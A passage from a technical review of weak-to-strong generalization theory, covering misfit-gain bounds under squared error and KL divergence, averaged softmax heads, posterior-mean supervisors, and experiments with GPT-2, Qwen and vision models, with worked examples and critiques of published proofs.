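A related result comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyse a target, a supervisor and a student that are each neural networks with one hidden layer. The target depends on a hidden factor that the supervisor lacks. They prove that the student's true error strictly increases with the strength of this factor, while the course of its training and its misfit stay the same. The error rises more steeply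 when the target network has more hidden units.

Here the supervisor lacks the factor and the student inherits that fault, so it adds nothing to misfit. Hara and Hino contrast this with a student too small to imitate its supervisor, which they identify by its persistently high misfit. They therefore treat high misfit as a failure of the student, whereas Charikar and colleagues treat it as a measure of improvement. Each reading suits its own setting. In ordinary distillation the supervisor is usually the better model, so most of what a small student fails to learn from it is likely to be correct.

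With true labels, one can estimate ε directly by training the student on them and measuring its error on held-out examples. No member of the class can have an error below ε, so apart from sampling error the estimate is never too low. An overestimate is safe because it makes the 4ε test stricter. Mulgund and Pabbaraju ran such a check for their classification experiments and found that the target was not realizable.

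Estimating how well a class can fit may take far fewer labels than finding the function that fits. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) proves this for linear functions of d features. On the order of √d labelled examples are enough to estimate the share of the labels' variance that the best linear function explains, whereas approximating that function takes on the order of d. For the 768 features of a standard BERT model, that means about 28 examples instead of 768, ignoring constant factors. If the labels contain no noise, the unexplained variance is ε.

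This result applies most directly to uncorrelated features of equal variance. It extends to features with an unknown covariance if the labels are a linear function plus independent noise, but the effect of an overlooked sea view is not independent noise. In weak-to-strong training, however, unlabelled inputs are plentiful, so one could in principle use them to estimate the covariance and rescale the features first. *Estimating decision tree learnability with polylogarithmic sample complexity* (2020) lists similar savings for nearest-neighbour methods, kernel regression and several other kinds of learning.

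Because ε depends on the student and the task but not on the supervisor, a developer with twenty candidate supervisors could estimate it once and then compare each supervisor's misfit with 4ε, using no further labels. With true labels, the developer could also estimate the gain directly, but would have to do so for each supervisor. For a task that people cannot grade, there are no labels for estimating either quantity, and the developer would have to assume that the value of ε on gradable tasks carries over.

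### Swapped roles and scarce pretraining data

When Charikar and colleagues swapped their two-layer and eight-layer networks, misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. They found the same when they swapped the noise levels of the two damaged copies of the true network, which gave the student the noisier features. In both cases, the plots of gain against misfit were mirror images of the originals.

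Charikar and colleagues had predicted this. If w is close to g, the student is about as far from w as from g, so misfit is roughly the student's error.

Suppose the supervisor, however inaccurate, is the best fit to the target within its own linear class, and that class also contains the student's function. The equality behind Theorem 1 then applies with the roles exchanged. The student's error equals the supervisor's error plus the misfit, so the gain is exactly −misfit. For example, suppose the supervisor prices houses by area, bedrooms and view, with weights fitted to the true prices, and a student trained on its estimates uses only area and bedrooms. Any disagreement between them then makes the student less accurate than the supervisor, even if both models omit many other factors that affect the price.

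This is a special case of a result by Li and Cai. Unlabelled data determine the gain if the supervisor was trained with a known linear rule, such as least squares, and the student's output has no component in the directions that rule removes from the target. The observer must then know the training rule as well as the supervisor's outputs.

In the experiment with scarce pretraining data, the larger network learned the worse features, and the plot resembled those from the experiments with swapped roles. Charikar and colleagues conclude that representation quality should decide which model counts as strong.

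The two pretraining budgets were 20,000 and 1,250 examples in total, and there are no results for budgets in between. If the supervisor's error outside the class is uncorrelated with the truth outside it, misfit is the sum of their average squares, and gain is the error's average square minus the truth's. At some intermediate budget the two average squares could be equal, and a large misfit would then come with no gain. Charikar and colleagues also used the same random seed for all their synthetic experiments, so the reversal might occur at a different budget with other networks.

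### A student limited only by its sample

In these experiments, the student's features limit what it can copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes that limit. Its supervisor and student are linear models with the same p features and the same training rule. The supervisor fits n noisy examples exactly. Because n is smaller than p, many sets of weights would do this, and the rule selects the one with the smallest sum of squares. The supervisor then labels m fresh inputs, and the student fits those labels exactly by the same rule.

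Geometrically, the student's weight vector is the projection of the supervisor's onto the span of the m training inputs. If m is at least p, the span includes every direction, so the two vectors are equal and misfit and gain are both zero. If m is smaller, the student lacks the part of the supervisor's vector that lies outside the span. It still fits every training label, so the misfit appears only on new inputs.

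Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variances of the features fall as 1, 2^−α, 3^−α and so on, so that a larger α concentrates more of the variance in the first few features. They simulated 1,000 trials per setting with p = 400 and n = 200:

| α | Noise variance | Average gain in the simulation | Predicted sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | negative up to m ≈ 17, then positive | 15 |
| 1.8 | 2 | positive throughout | none |
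| 2.2 | 0.5 | negative up to m ≈ 38, then positive | 34 |
| 2.2 | 2 | positive up to m ≈ 3, negative up to m ≈ 29, then positive | 4 and 28 |

A student with no advantage in size, features or training method can therefore beat its supervisor. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the favourable sample sizes as an intermediate range, in which more labels add both signal and the supervisor's noise. In this first model, though, too many labels never make the student worse than its supervisor, and the gain shrinks to zero as m approaches p.

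The 4ε condition does not apply to this student. Both models can represent every linear function, including the target, so ε is zero. If training found the best fit over the whole distribution, any misfit would imply a gain, but the student would have no misfit because it would copy the supervisor exactly. All the misfit here comes from incomplete fitting, and when m is small it often accompanies a loss rather than a gain.

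One can try to rescue the split between dropped error and dropped truth by treating the span of the m inputs as the student's effective class. This works when all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance. On average, the student then drops the same fraction, 1 − m/p, of the supervisor's error and of the target, which gives

gain = (1 − m/p) × (supervisor's error − E[g²])

The student outperforms the supervisor only if the supervisor is less accurate than a model that always predicts zero. With equal variances, Zeinalpour and Najafi's formula gives a positive gain once the noise variance exceeds p − n. Their statement that no gain can occur in this case, because the student weakens signal and error alike, therefore holds only for moderate noise.

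The split fails when the features have unequal variances, because the student chooses the smallest weights that fit the labels, and these may not give the predictions closest to the supervisor's. For example, take two independent features with variances 16 and 1. Suppose the target is zero everywhere and the supervisor wrongly outputs the second feature, so its error is 1. The supervisor labels a single input, (2, 1), with the answer 1. The smallest weights that reproduce this label are 0.4 and 0.2. The larger weight falls on the feature with the larger variance, and the student's error is 16 × 0.4² + 0.2² = 2.6. The effective class contains the target, but the misfit is 3.2 and the gain is −1.6. Among functions whose weights are multiples of (2, 1), the closest to the supervisor has weights 2/65 and 1/65. A student that learned this function would have a smaller error than the supervisor,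 as Theorem 1 requires.

The same effect helps explain why α = 2 is a dividing line. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formula for the gain separates the signal the student loses from the label noise it inherits. When p is very large and m is a fixed fraction of p, the lost signal becomes negligible, and noise alone determines the sign of the gain. If that fraction is small, the formula implies that noise contributes α − 1 times as much to the student's error as to the supervisor's. The student therefore has 0.8 times the supervisor's noise error at α = 1.8 and 1.2 times at α = 2.2. Missing signal can explain the losses at α = 1.8 and small m, but at α = 2.2 the student also amplifies the supervisor's noise.

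At very small m, the student gains simply because the noisy supervisor does worse than a model that always predicts zero. At α = 1.8 and a noise variance of 2, the formula for the supervisor's error gives about 3.6, while always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.9. A student that has learned almost nothing therefore beats the supervisor. At a noise variance of 0.5, the supervisor's error is about 0.9, and the same student does worse than the supervisor.

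Stopping training early can have a similar filtering effect. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a bound for a student that trains for fewer steps than its supervisor. If the two models' features align in certain ways, the student inherits the supervisor's error in the leading directions and dampens it in the rest. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more supervisor-labelled examples eventually drove the gain towards zero. That pattern is consistent with a limited sample acting as a filter, but gradual imitation during longer training could also produce it.

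Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model gives the two networks different random features and removes the label noise. In one configuration with p = 400, the target depends on 20 high-variance inputs, the supervisor has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formulas give a gain when the number of examples, m, is between about 45 and 143, and again when m is above about 650. Between these ranges, the student's error rises sharply at m = 320, where m equals the number of student features. Above 650, adding labels only helps. As m grows without limit, the student approaches the exact projection of the supervisor onto the student's 320 features, and the inside/outside formula applies without correction. The student has lower error than the supervisor in this limit because the supervisor's error outside those features is larger than the part of the target outside them.

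## Cross-entropy and the direction of the divergence

Squared error suits numerical answers such as prices. A classifier outputs a probability for each possible answer, and developers usually train it with cross-entropy, a loss based on logarithms. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (ICML 2025) extend the projection theorem of Charikar and colleagues to this loss. The gain is again at least the misfit, but only if the student trains on an unusual objective that swaps student and supervisor in the formula.

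### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose a house has a true probability p of selling within a month, and a model forecasts q. The model's loss is −log q if the house sells and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, using natural logarithms. The average loss is the cross-entropy:

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

Unless the outcome is certain, even the perfect forecast q = p has a positive average loss, which is the entropy of p. Subtracting the entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

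KL(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the forecast is right and positive otherwise. With more than two classes, it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all of them.

The entropy depends only on the target, so it cancels when we subtract the student's error from the supervisor's. The gain is therefore the same in cross-entropy and in KL divergence. Experimenters can estimate it from labelled examples, without knowing the true probabilities, by averaging −log of the probability each model gave to the correct label.

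Exchanging the two arguments changes the value. KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37, for example, while KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51. This gives two versions of misfit:

- **Forward KL**, KL(w‖s), has the supervisor's output first. Minimising it is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy training on the supervisor's probabilities.
- **Reverse KL**, KL(s‖w), has the student's output first.

Forward KL is large when the student gives almost no probability to an answer that is reasonably likely under the supervisor, and reverse KL is large when the roles are swapped. Suppose the student must give the same forecast for two equally common kinds of house, and the supervisor's forecasts are 0.5 and 0.999. Under forward KL, the student's best forecast is the average of the two probabilities, 0.75. Under reverse KL, the best forecast comes from averaging the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which gives the 0.999 forecast much more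 influence and yields 0.97.

### The projection inequality beyond squared loss

Squared error and KL divergence are both Bregman divergences, named after the mathematician Lev Bregman. To construct one, take a smooth function ψ whose graph curves upward everywhere. The tangent to the graph at y lies below the graph at every other point x, and the Bregman divergence is the size of the gap:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)·(x − y)

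If ψ(x) = x², the gap is (x − y)². If ψ is negative entropy, the gap is KL(x‖y), and the slope ψ′(y) is the log-odds of y. With several classes, the slope becomes a vector and the product becomes a sum over classes.

Writing out the three divergences between target, student and supervisor and averaging over inputs gives

**gain = misfit + E[(g − s)·(ψ′(s) − ψ′(w))]**

Here the target is the first argument in both errors, and the student is the first argument in the misfit D(s, w). For squared loss, this is the earlier identity, which holds for any three functions.

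The small-step argument for squared loss then also applies here. The last term is the rate at which the misfit D(s, w) changes as the student starts to move towards the target. If the student minimises D(s, w) over a convex class that contains the target, this rate cannot be negative, so the gain is at least the misfit. This result is called the generalised Pythagorean inequality.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju state the result for Bregman losses in general as their Theorem 4.1, under a mild continuity condition that KL satisfies. Their Corollary 4.2 gives the version for classification. If the class is convex and contains the target, and the student minimises reverse KL, then

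**student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − E[KL(s‖w)] + η**

The slack η is zero at an exact minimum, and training can make it as small as desired by getting close enough to the minimum. The proof gives no practical threshold for this. It assumes finitely many possible inputs, and the tolerance shrinks as the rarest input becomes less likely. All outputs must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the supervisor may otherwise be arbitrarily bad.

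*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently proves the same inequality. It also gives a version for approximate targets and finite samples, in which the student's error exceeds the limit by at most terms of order √ε and 1/√n. ε is the KL error of the same model trained on true labels, and n is the number of inputs that the supervisor labels.

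The 1/√n rate would improve on the fourth-root rate in Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2, but the published proof does not establish it. The proof first bounds the average of a log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal student's probability to the fitted student's. It then treats this average as still small after the log-ratio is multiplied by weights of either sign. This step is invalid in general, because positive and negative values can cancel in the first average and add up in the second. The proof does show that the KL divergence between the two students is of order 1/√n, but Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a difference in probabilities by the square root of a KL divergence, then gives only the fourth-root rate.

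### A worked example

Suppose a student must give the same probability for two equally likely inputs. The supervisor labels them 0.5 and 0.9, and the true probability is 0.9 for both. Minimizing reverse KL averages the log-odds of the labels, 0 and log 9, which gives log 3, or a probability of 0.75. Minimizing forward KL averages the probabilities and gives 0.70.

| | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
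| Student's answer | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Supervisor's error | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Student's error | 0.072 | 0.116 |
| Gain | 0.112 | 0.068 |
| Misfit, by the training loss | 0.112 | 0.102 |

Errors in the table are KL divergences with the target as the first argument, so the gains are also gains in cross-entropy. The gain equals the misfit with reverse KL but is only two-thirds of the misfit with forward KL, even though the class is convex and contains the target, and the fit is exact.

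The equality for reverse KL would hold for any constant target, because the student can move up or down from 0.75 and neither move reduces its misfit. The gain from forward KL depends on the target. If the true probability were 0.5, forward KL would give a gain of 0.168, which is larger than both its misfit and the 0.112 gain from reverse KL. In this example, reverse KL produces the better student only when the true probability is above about 0.725. The theorem makes the gain under reverse KL predictable but does not guarantee that it is as large as possible.

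### Where the proof fails for the usual loss

Yao and colleagues explain why their proof doesn't carry over to forward KL. Starting from a misfit with the supervisor first, the matching identity is

KL(w‖g) = KL(s‖g) + KL(w‖s) + (w − s)·log(s/g)

where every term is an average over inputs and the last is also a sum over classes. As before, one wants to show that the last term is not negative. Moving the student a small step towards the target shows that the average of −(w − s)·(g − s)/s is not negative. For reverse KL, the product term grows in proportion to the length of the step, so its sign for a small step is also its sign for the whole distance. The logarithm destroys this proportionality.

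The two expressions differ by a remainder. Let

r = (g − s)/s − log(g/s)

which is never negative. Then the last term of the identity equals the quantity from the small step plus the average of (w − s)·r. The factor w − s takes both signs, so this average can be negative. The extra assumption is that it isn't. In effect, the remainder must be larger, on balance, where the supervisor gives an answer more probability than the student does. Yao and colleagues say that they do not know whether this holds, and anyone without the target cannot check it, because r contains g.

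Even with the assumption, the inequality bounds the fall in KL(·‖g), where the target g is now the second argument, whereas cross-entropy corresponds to KL(g‖·). In the worked example, the remainder is zero because w − s averages to zero and r is the same on both inputs. KL(w‖g) averages 0.255 and KL(s‖g) is 0.154. The difference is exactly the forward misfit of 0.102, but the gain in cross-entropy is only 0.068.

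This affects how to read the tests in a second paper by the same group, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The group used both losses to train small synthetic networks whose outputs formed a probability distribution over inputs instead of classes. Gain was close to misfit with both losses, and they suggest that forward KL may have a similar guarantee. For the forward runs, however, they measured both errors with the target as the second argument. The results therefore support the inequality for KL(·‖g) but don't show whether forward misfit predicts a gain in cross-entropy.

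A weaker guarantee holds for cross-entropy under the usual loss. Suppose the model class is convex and contains the target, and the student is the exact best fit in forward KL. Moving the student slightly towards the target cannot improve the fit, so the average of g·w/s, summed over classes, is at most 1. The gain in cross-entropy is the average of −log(w/s), weighted by the target's probabilities. Because −log is convex, this gain is at least −log of the weighted average of w/s, which is at least zero. Under these assumptions, ordinary training therefore can't give the student a higher cross-entropy than its supervisor, but misfit no longer sets a lower limit on the improvement.

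### Softmax heads and their averages

The convexity assumption is harder to satisfy in classification than in regression. A classifier's last layer computes weighted sums of the features, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities. With two classes, the weighted sum is the log-odds, so averaging the weights of two such layers averages their log-odds. Corollary 4.2 requires a model class that contains the average of their probabilities instead.

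For example, suppose a head takes one feature as input, with the values 0, 1 and 2. Each increase of 1 must multiply the odds by the same factor. One head can give probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a factor of 1. Another can give 0.5, 0.9 and 0.988, with a factor of 9. Their average is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.744. The odds then rise by a factor of 2.33 and then 1.24, so no single head can produce these probabilities.

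Mulgund and Pabbaraju's remedy is to give the student k heads on the same frozen features and output a weighted average of their probabilities. Training chooses the heads and the weights together. The set of all averages, with no limit on k, is convex, and it contains the target if one head does. Representing every member exactly could take one head more than the number of distinct inputs, which is impractical. Their Theorem 4.3 shows that fewer heads come close. With c classes, and training that comes close enough to the minimum,

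**student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − misfit + O(√(c/k))**

The misfit is again reverse KL. The theorem also requires every head in the class to keep its probabilities away from zero, which a penalty on large weights can enforce.

The error term comes from a sampling argument. The best unrestricted average may combine a huge number of heads. If we draw k of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average the draws equally, the result varies around the original average, which raises the expected misfit by order c/k. At least one set of k heads does as well as this expectation or better, so the best student with k heads has a misfit within order c/k of the smallest possible. By the projection inequality, that student's KL divergence from the ideal student is also of order c/k. Converting this divergence into a difference in error against the target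 introduces a square root, as it did for finite samples.

The constants in this term are large. Suppose there are two classes and no head may give either class a probability below 0.1. With 100 heads, the explicit bound in the proof allows an error of about 2.2. A forecast of 0.5 on every input has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so the theorem isn't useful at this size. Reducing the main part of the term to 0.1 would take 50,000 heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju report numerical evidence that a better proof would reduce the allowed error at 100 heads to about 0.7, and they note that the error in their experiments appears much smaller than the theorem allows.

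Averaging heads also makes training harder. Fitting one softmax head with ordinary cross-entropy is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. The problem is not convex with k heads and reverse KL, so training may not get close to the best fit, which the theorem requires it to do.

A misfit theorem holds for a single softmax head if error is measured as KL(s‖g) rather than KL(g‖s). The class is convex in log-odds, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju's table of Bregman losses includes one that works on log-odds directly. Applying Theorem 4.1 to that loss makes the training objective forward KL, the usual one. KL(s‖g) is then lower than KL(w‖g) by at least KL(w‖s), without averaging heads or making an assumption about a remainder. The drawback is that KL(s‖g) is infinite when the target is certain and the student is not, and estimating it requires the true probabilities, which labelled examples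 don't supply.

### Tests with averaged heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated Charikar and colleagues' synthetic set-up with pretrained features, this time on classification tasks with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. The student had 100 heads. Gain was approximately equal to misfit throughout, though the points scattered more widely with 100 classes.

They then used language models from the GPT-2 family. The smallest, GPT-2 itself, supervised GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL on four datasets:

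- BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage
- SciQ, which consists of science exam questions
- CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading comprehension
- Amazon Polarity, which asks whether a product review is positive

They split the training data in the usual way but trained only the output heads of both models. Each student had 100 heads and a penalty on large weights, and they averaged the results over ten random starts. They left out a fifth dataset, of human preferences between chatbot replies, because earlier results on it were too noisy.

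Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all four datasets, misfit rose and test loss fell as student size increased from medium to large to XL. The results for images were similar. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both students used features from self-supervised pretraining, and the one with the larger misfit again had the lower loss.

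These comparisons involve three students per text dataset and two per image dataset, always with the same supervisor. Misfit rises with student quality, so the pattern would appear even if misfit only reflected how far a student is from GPT-2 in size. The pattern is consistent with the theorem, but it can't separate the effect of misfit from the effect of better features.

The inequality itself failed on the real data. Misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which the theorem allows only within its error term. To test how much of this discrepancy came from the number of heads, k, Mulgund and Pabbaraju set k to 1, 10, 50 and 100 for the largest student on each dataset. The discrepancy shrank as k rose, but beyond a certain point more heads made little difference, so having too few heads can explain only part of it.

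Only ImageNet showed no such decline. It has 1,000 classes, so √(c/k) is still 3.2 with 100 heads, compared with 0.14 for a task with two classes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that the number of classes dominates the error there, but they did not test this explanation by trying larger values of k.

They attribute much of the remaining discrepancy to the target, which their check with true labels had shown to lie outside the student class. So they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best student trained on true labels, and measured both models' errors against these predictions. The student class contains this new target by construction. Gain then matched misfit much more closely across the text and image datasets, except for ImageNet, which they left out of the plot because its values were far off the scale.

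The substitution supports their diagnosis, but it also changes what gain means. By this measure, a student that moves towards the best function in its class has a positive gain even if the supervisor was closer to the truth than the student is. Someone who needs correct answers has to measure gain against the true labels, and by that measure the improvement was smaller than the misfit.

### Lower loss and lower accuracy

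The theorem bounds cross-entropy but not accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model's most probable class is correct. Accuracy can fall even when every assumption holds. In the constant-student example, suppose the true probability is 0.6 on both inputs and the supervisor predicts 0.6 and 0.04. Reverse KL then gives a student that predicts 0.2 on both.

| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
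| Answers | 0.6 and 0.04 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Average KL error | 0.637 | 0.382 |
| Predicted classes | positive, negative | negative, negative |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |

The gain and the misfit are both 0.255. The supervisor's extreme answer on the second input had a high cross-entropy, and the student's answer there was less extreme. But fitting the same label lowered the student's prediction below 0.5 on the first input, where the supervisor had chosen the more likely class.

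In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's text experiments on SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity, accuracy never fell as students grew larger. They don't report the same for BoolQ. On both image datasets, accuracy rose with misfit. ViT-B/8's ImageNet accuracy exceeded the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues obtained with the same pair of models. The two procedures differ in the direction of the loss and the number of heads, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. On text, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's accuracies were lower than those of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned whole networks.

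Yao and colleagues compared the losses by the accuracy of the models trained with them. The models learned to pick which of two replies people had preferred, using one dataset about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Each model trained on 4,000 examples for one epoch. Yao and colleagues ran twelve combinations of supervisor, student and dataset in each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

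Yao and colleagues argue that reverse KL should help because weak supervisors give unreliable probabilities to the less likely classes, and forward KL forces the student to copy them. In the GPT-2 family, reverse KL gave the more accurate student in all twelve combinations. In the Pythia family, reverse losses did better in only seven. They suggest that Pythia supervisors are less noisy, which leaves less to correct. But every task had only two classes, so these experiments can't test whether reverse KL protects a student from noise spread over many wrong answers. They also acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme errors because it favors confident labels.

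They also tested reverse cross-entropy, which equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's output. Minimising it therefore rewards the student for being certain. In the GPT-2 family, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in ten of twelve combinations. On the harmlessness data, it also did better when they added the term from Burns and colleagues that reinforces the student's confidence.

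The stated bound for reverse cross-entropy does not hold in general. When the supervisor's answers are 0.5 and 0.9, a constant student minimises this loss by giving the highest probability its class allows. If that is 0.999999 and the true probability is 0.9, the student's cross-entropy is 1.38, which exceeds both the bound of 0.75 and the supervisor's 0.51. The student's accuracy is still 90%, the highest possible on this task, because accuracy depends only on which class the student ranks first.

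## Bounds that average over the supervisor's training

The theorems so far apply to one supervisor and one student, and they make assumptions about which functions the student can reach. Xu and colleagues assume neither convexity nor realizability. They treat both models as random, since a different training sample or random start would have produced a different supervisor, and so a different student. Their theorem concerns the gain averaged over these possible outcomes.

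### The average of the possible supervisors

Suppose two equally likely training runs produce supervisors that value a house at 290 and 330 (in thousands of euros). If the true price is 300, their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. The mean of the two estimates, 310, has a squared error of 100, which is 400 less. If the true price is 200, the average squared error is 12,500 and the squared error of the mean is 12,100, so the difference is again 400. This difference always equals the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean, so anyone can compute it without knowing the true price.

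A student that answered 310 in both runs would therefore have a misfit of 400 and a gain of 400. But trained students usually pick up some of the random effects of their supervisor's training, so they also vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues average only over the supervisors that could have led to a particular student, weighting each by its probability given that student. They call the result the "posterior mean" teacher, written here as w̄.

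Start again from the identity for any three functions, with E now an average over training runs as well as inputs:

gain = misfit + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w)]

Group together all the runs that end with the same student. Within a group, g − s has the same value at any given input and only w varies, so replacing w by its group mean leaves the average unchanged:

**gain = misfit + 2·E[(g − s)(s − w̄)]**

If the student's output equals w̄ on every input, the last term is zero and gain equals misfit. The derivation does not use a student class, so the class need not be convex or contain the target, and the student need not be the best fit to its labels.

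Suppose a house is worth 300. The supervisor's estimate is 300 ± 20 ± 10, where both signs depend on the random draw of its training data. The student copies the first deviation but not the second. A student that estimates 320 could have learned from a supervisor that estimated 310 or one that estimated 330, so w̄ is 320 and the condition holds. This is the first row of the table, and the other rows change one or both models.

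| Supervisor's estimate | Student's estimate | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ± 20 ± 10 | 300 ± 20 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 350 ± 20 ± 10 | 350 ± 20 | 3,000 | 2,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 ± 20 ± 10 | 290 ± 20 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| 350 ± 20 ± 10 | 340 ± 20 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |

The gain of 100 in the first row is an average over runs. In half of them, the supervisor is off by 10 and the student by 20, a gain of −300. In the other half, the supervisor is off by 30 and the gain is 500. A developer who trains one supervisor and one student gets one of these outcomes, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The effects of chance in training may average out over many inputs, but not if a single chance event shifts the supervisor's answers on all of them.

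In the second row, the possible supervisors overprice the house by 50 on average. The student copies this bias, which adds 2,500 to both models' errors and nothing to misfit or gain. Averaging more supervisors wouldn't remove it. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) gives the general rule that if each supervisor's bias consists of a shared part and an independent individual part, averaging k supervisors divides the expected square of the individual part by k and leaves the shared part unchanged. *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation* (2026) adds that supervisors with common training data or similar architectures tend to have correlated errors, which makes averaging even less effective.

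In the last two rows, the student also answers 10 lower than w̄. Misfit is 200 in both, but the gain is 0 in one and 1,000 in the other. Once the student departs from w̄, we need the true price to tell whether it moved in a good direction.

### An explicit residual with the student's error inside

Let R be the average squared distance between the student and w̄. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the product term and gives the theorem of Xu and colleagues (their Theorem 4.1) for squared loss:

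**gain ≥ misfit − 2√(student's error × R)**

The subtracted term is the residual ε that earlier misfit bounds left largely implicit. It is now explicit, but it contains the student's error on the target, which the theorem is supposed to bound. Estimating that error requires true labels, and someone who has them could measure the gain directly. Estimating R requires no true labels, but would take many training runs to find out which supervisors lead to which students.

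Rearranging the inequality removes the student's error from the right-hand side. What remains is the triangle inequality:

√(student's error) ≤ √R + √(error of w̄)

A student close to an accurate average is itself accurate, however the models were trained, which explains why the theorem holds without assumptions. Xu and colleagues also prove a version for two models trained independently of each other, with the average of all supervisors in place of w̄. The earlier theorems used convexity and realizability to fix the sign of the product term, which this theorem leaves undetermined. In the last row of the table, the product term adds 800 to the gain, while the bound allows for a loss of up to 894.

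The loss is greatest when the supervisor doesn't vary, or when the student's parameters are enough to identify exactly which supervisor trained it. In both cases w̄ equals w, and R equals the misfit. The earlier student, which must answer with a constant, learns from the labels 2 and 6 when the true answer is 2, so its misfit and its error are both 4. The new bound guarantees only that the gain is at least −4, whereas Theorem 1 of Charikar and colleagues gives the correct value of 4. Xu and colleagues recover that theorem, but from the exact product term, before they apply Cauchy–Schwarz.

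The theorem has the same form for other Bregman losses. When error is measured by cross-entropy, the misfit is reverse KL, and the average is taken over the supervisors' log-probabilities instead of their probabilities. A companion inequality uses forward KL, as ordinary training does, but the error it bounds has the target as the second argument, and its residual is infinite if the target puts all its probability on one label.

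### The ridge-regression example

Xu and colleagues give one setting in which they can prove that the residual vanishes while misfit does not. Each input consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d. The supervisor computes a weighted sum of them, and its weights are random, with variance B around some average weights. The student passes the inputs through a fixed layer of random linear features and fits a final layer by ridge regression on m inputs that the supervisor has labelled. The ratio m/d tends to γ₂, which is below 1, and the number of student features grows much faster than d. Then

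misfit → B(1 − γ₂) and R → 0

so the gain also tends to B(1 − γ₂).

With so many features, the ridge penalty becomes negligible, and the student learns the smallest weights that reproduce its labels. As in the first model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, these are the supervisor's weights projected onto the span of the m inputs. The span covers a share γ₂ of all directions, and the misfit arises because the student has zero weight in the others.

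Its labels contain no information about the supervisor's weights in those other directions. The posterior mean there is the average weight over all supervisors, while the student's weight is zero, so R can vanish only if the average supervisor contributes almost nothing. The assumptions guarantee this because they keep the sum of the squared average weights below a fixed constant as d grows. The average supervisor's mean squared output is that sum divided by d, so it tends to zero. The variance of the random part of the output stays at B.

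In the limit, then, the supervisors are pure noise around zero. For any fixed target with a finite average square, the errors work out as follows:

- supervisor's error → E[g²] + B
- student's error → E[g²] + Bγ₂
- error of a model that always predicts zero = E[g²]

The student beats its supervisor because it copies only part of the noise. It still does worse than a student with no features, which would learn nothing, predict zero and gain the full B. More labels make the student worse. Requiring the supervisors to be right on average doesn't help, because under these assumptions the target would then have to be zero too.

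Without the vanishing average, the earlier formula for features of equal variance applies. If the supervisors are right on average and the target's average square stays at M, then in the same limit

misfit → (1 − γ₂)(B + M) and gain → (1 − γ₂)(B − M)

If B is 1, M is 4 and γ₂ is ½, misfit is 2.5 and the gain is −1.5. The published example proves that misfit can stay positive while the residual vanishes, but it is no reason to expect a gain when the supervisor has learned something about the task.

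### Ensembles of supervisors in language models

To test the theory on trained networks, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of GPT-2 and Qwen models. GPT-2 supervised the three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. For Amazon Polarity, they drew five disjoint sets of 10,000 examples, trained a supervisor on half of each set and a student on the other half, and repeated this with four random seeds. For tweet sentiment, they used three sets of 14,000 examples and five seeds.

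They then averaged the supervisors' log-probabilities and trained students on the combined labels. These students consistently had a lower test loss than students of a single supervisor. Xu and colleagues treat the ensemble as a stand-in for the posterior mean, though it averages all the supervisors, not just those that could have led to a particular student. Better labels alone would also explain the result. An ensemble is more accurate than its average member, so its student can do better than a single supervisor's student without improving on the ensemble.

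Better labels don't always help, either. *EnsemW2S* (2024) used AdaBoost, a method that trains models in sequence and concentrates on earlier mistakes, to combine weak supervisors. This raised the supervisors' accuracy on science questions split into easy and hard ones. But students at least as large as GPT-2-XL showed no improvement when the supervisors were as small as GPT-2.

Xu and colleagues also split each student's loss into bias, the error of the average student over all runs, and variance, the spread of individual students around that average. Bias was much larger than variance, and the loss fell mainly through bias as students grew. The posterior-mean mechanism doesn't predict this. If every student equalled its w̄, the average student would equal the average supervisor, so their bias would be the same and the whole gain would come from lower variance. The drop in bias must therefore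 have another cause, such as better features in the larger models, unless the smaller students added bias that the larger ones avoided.

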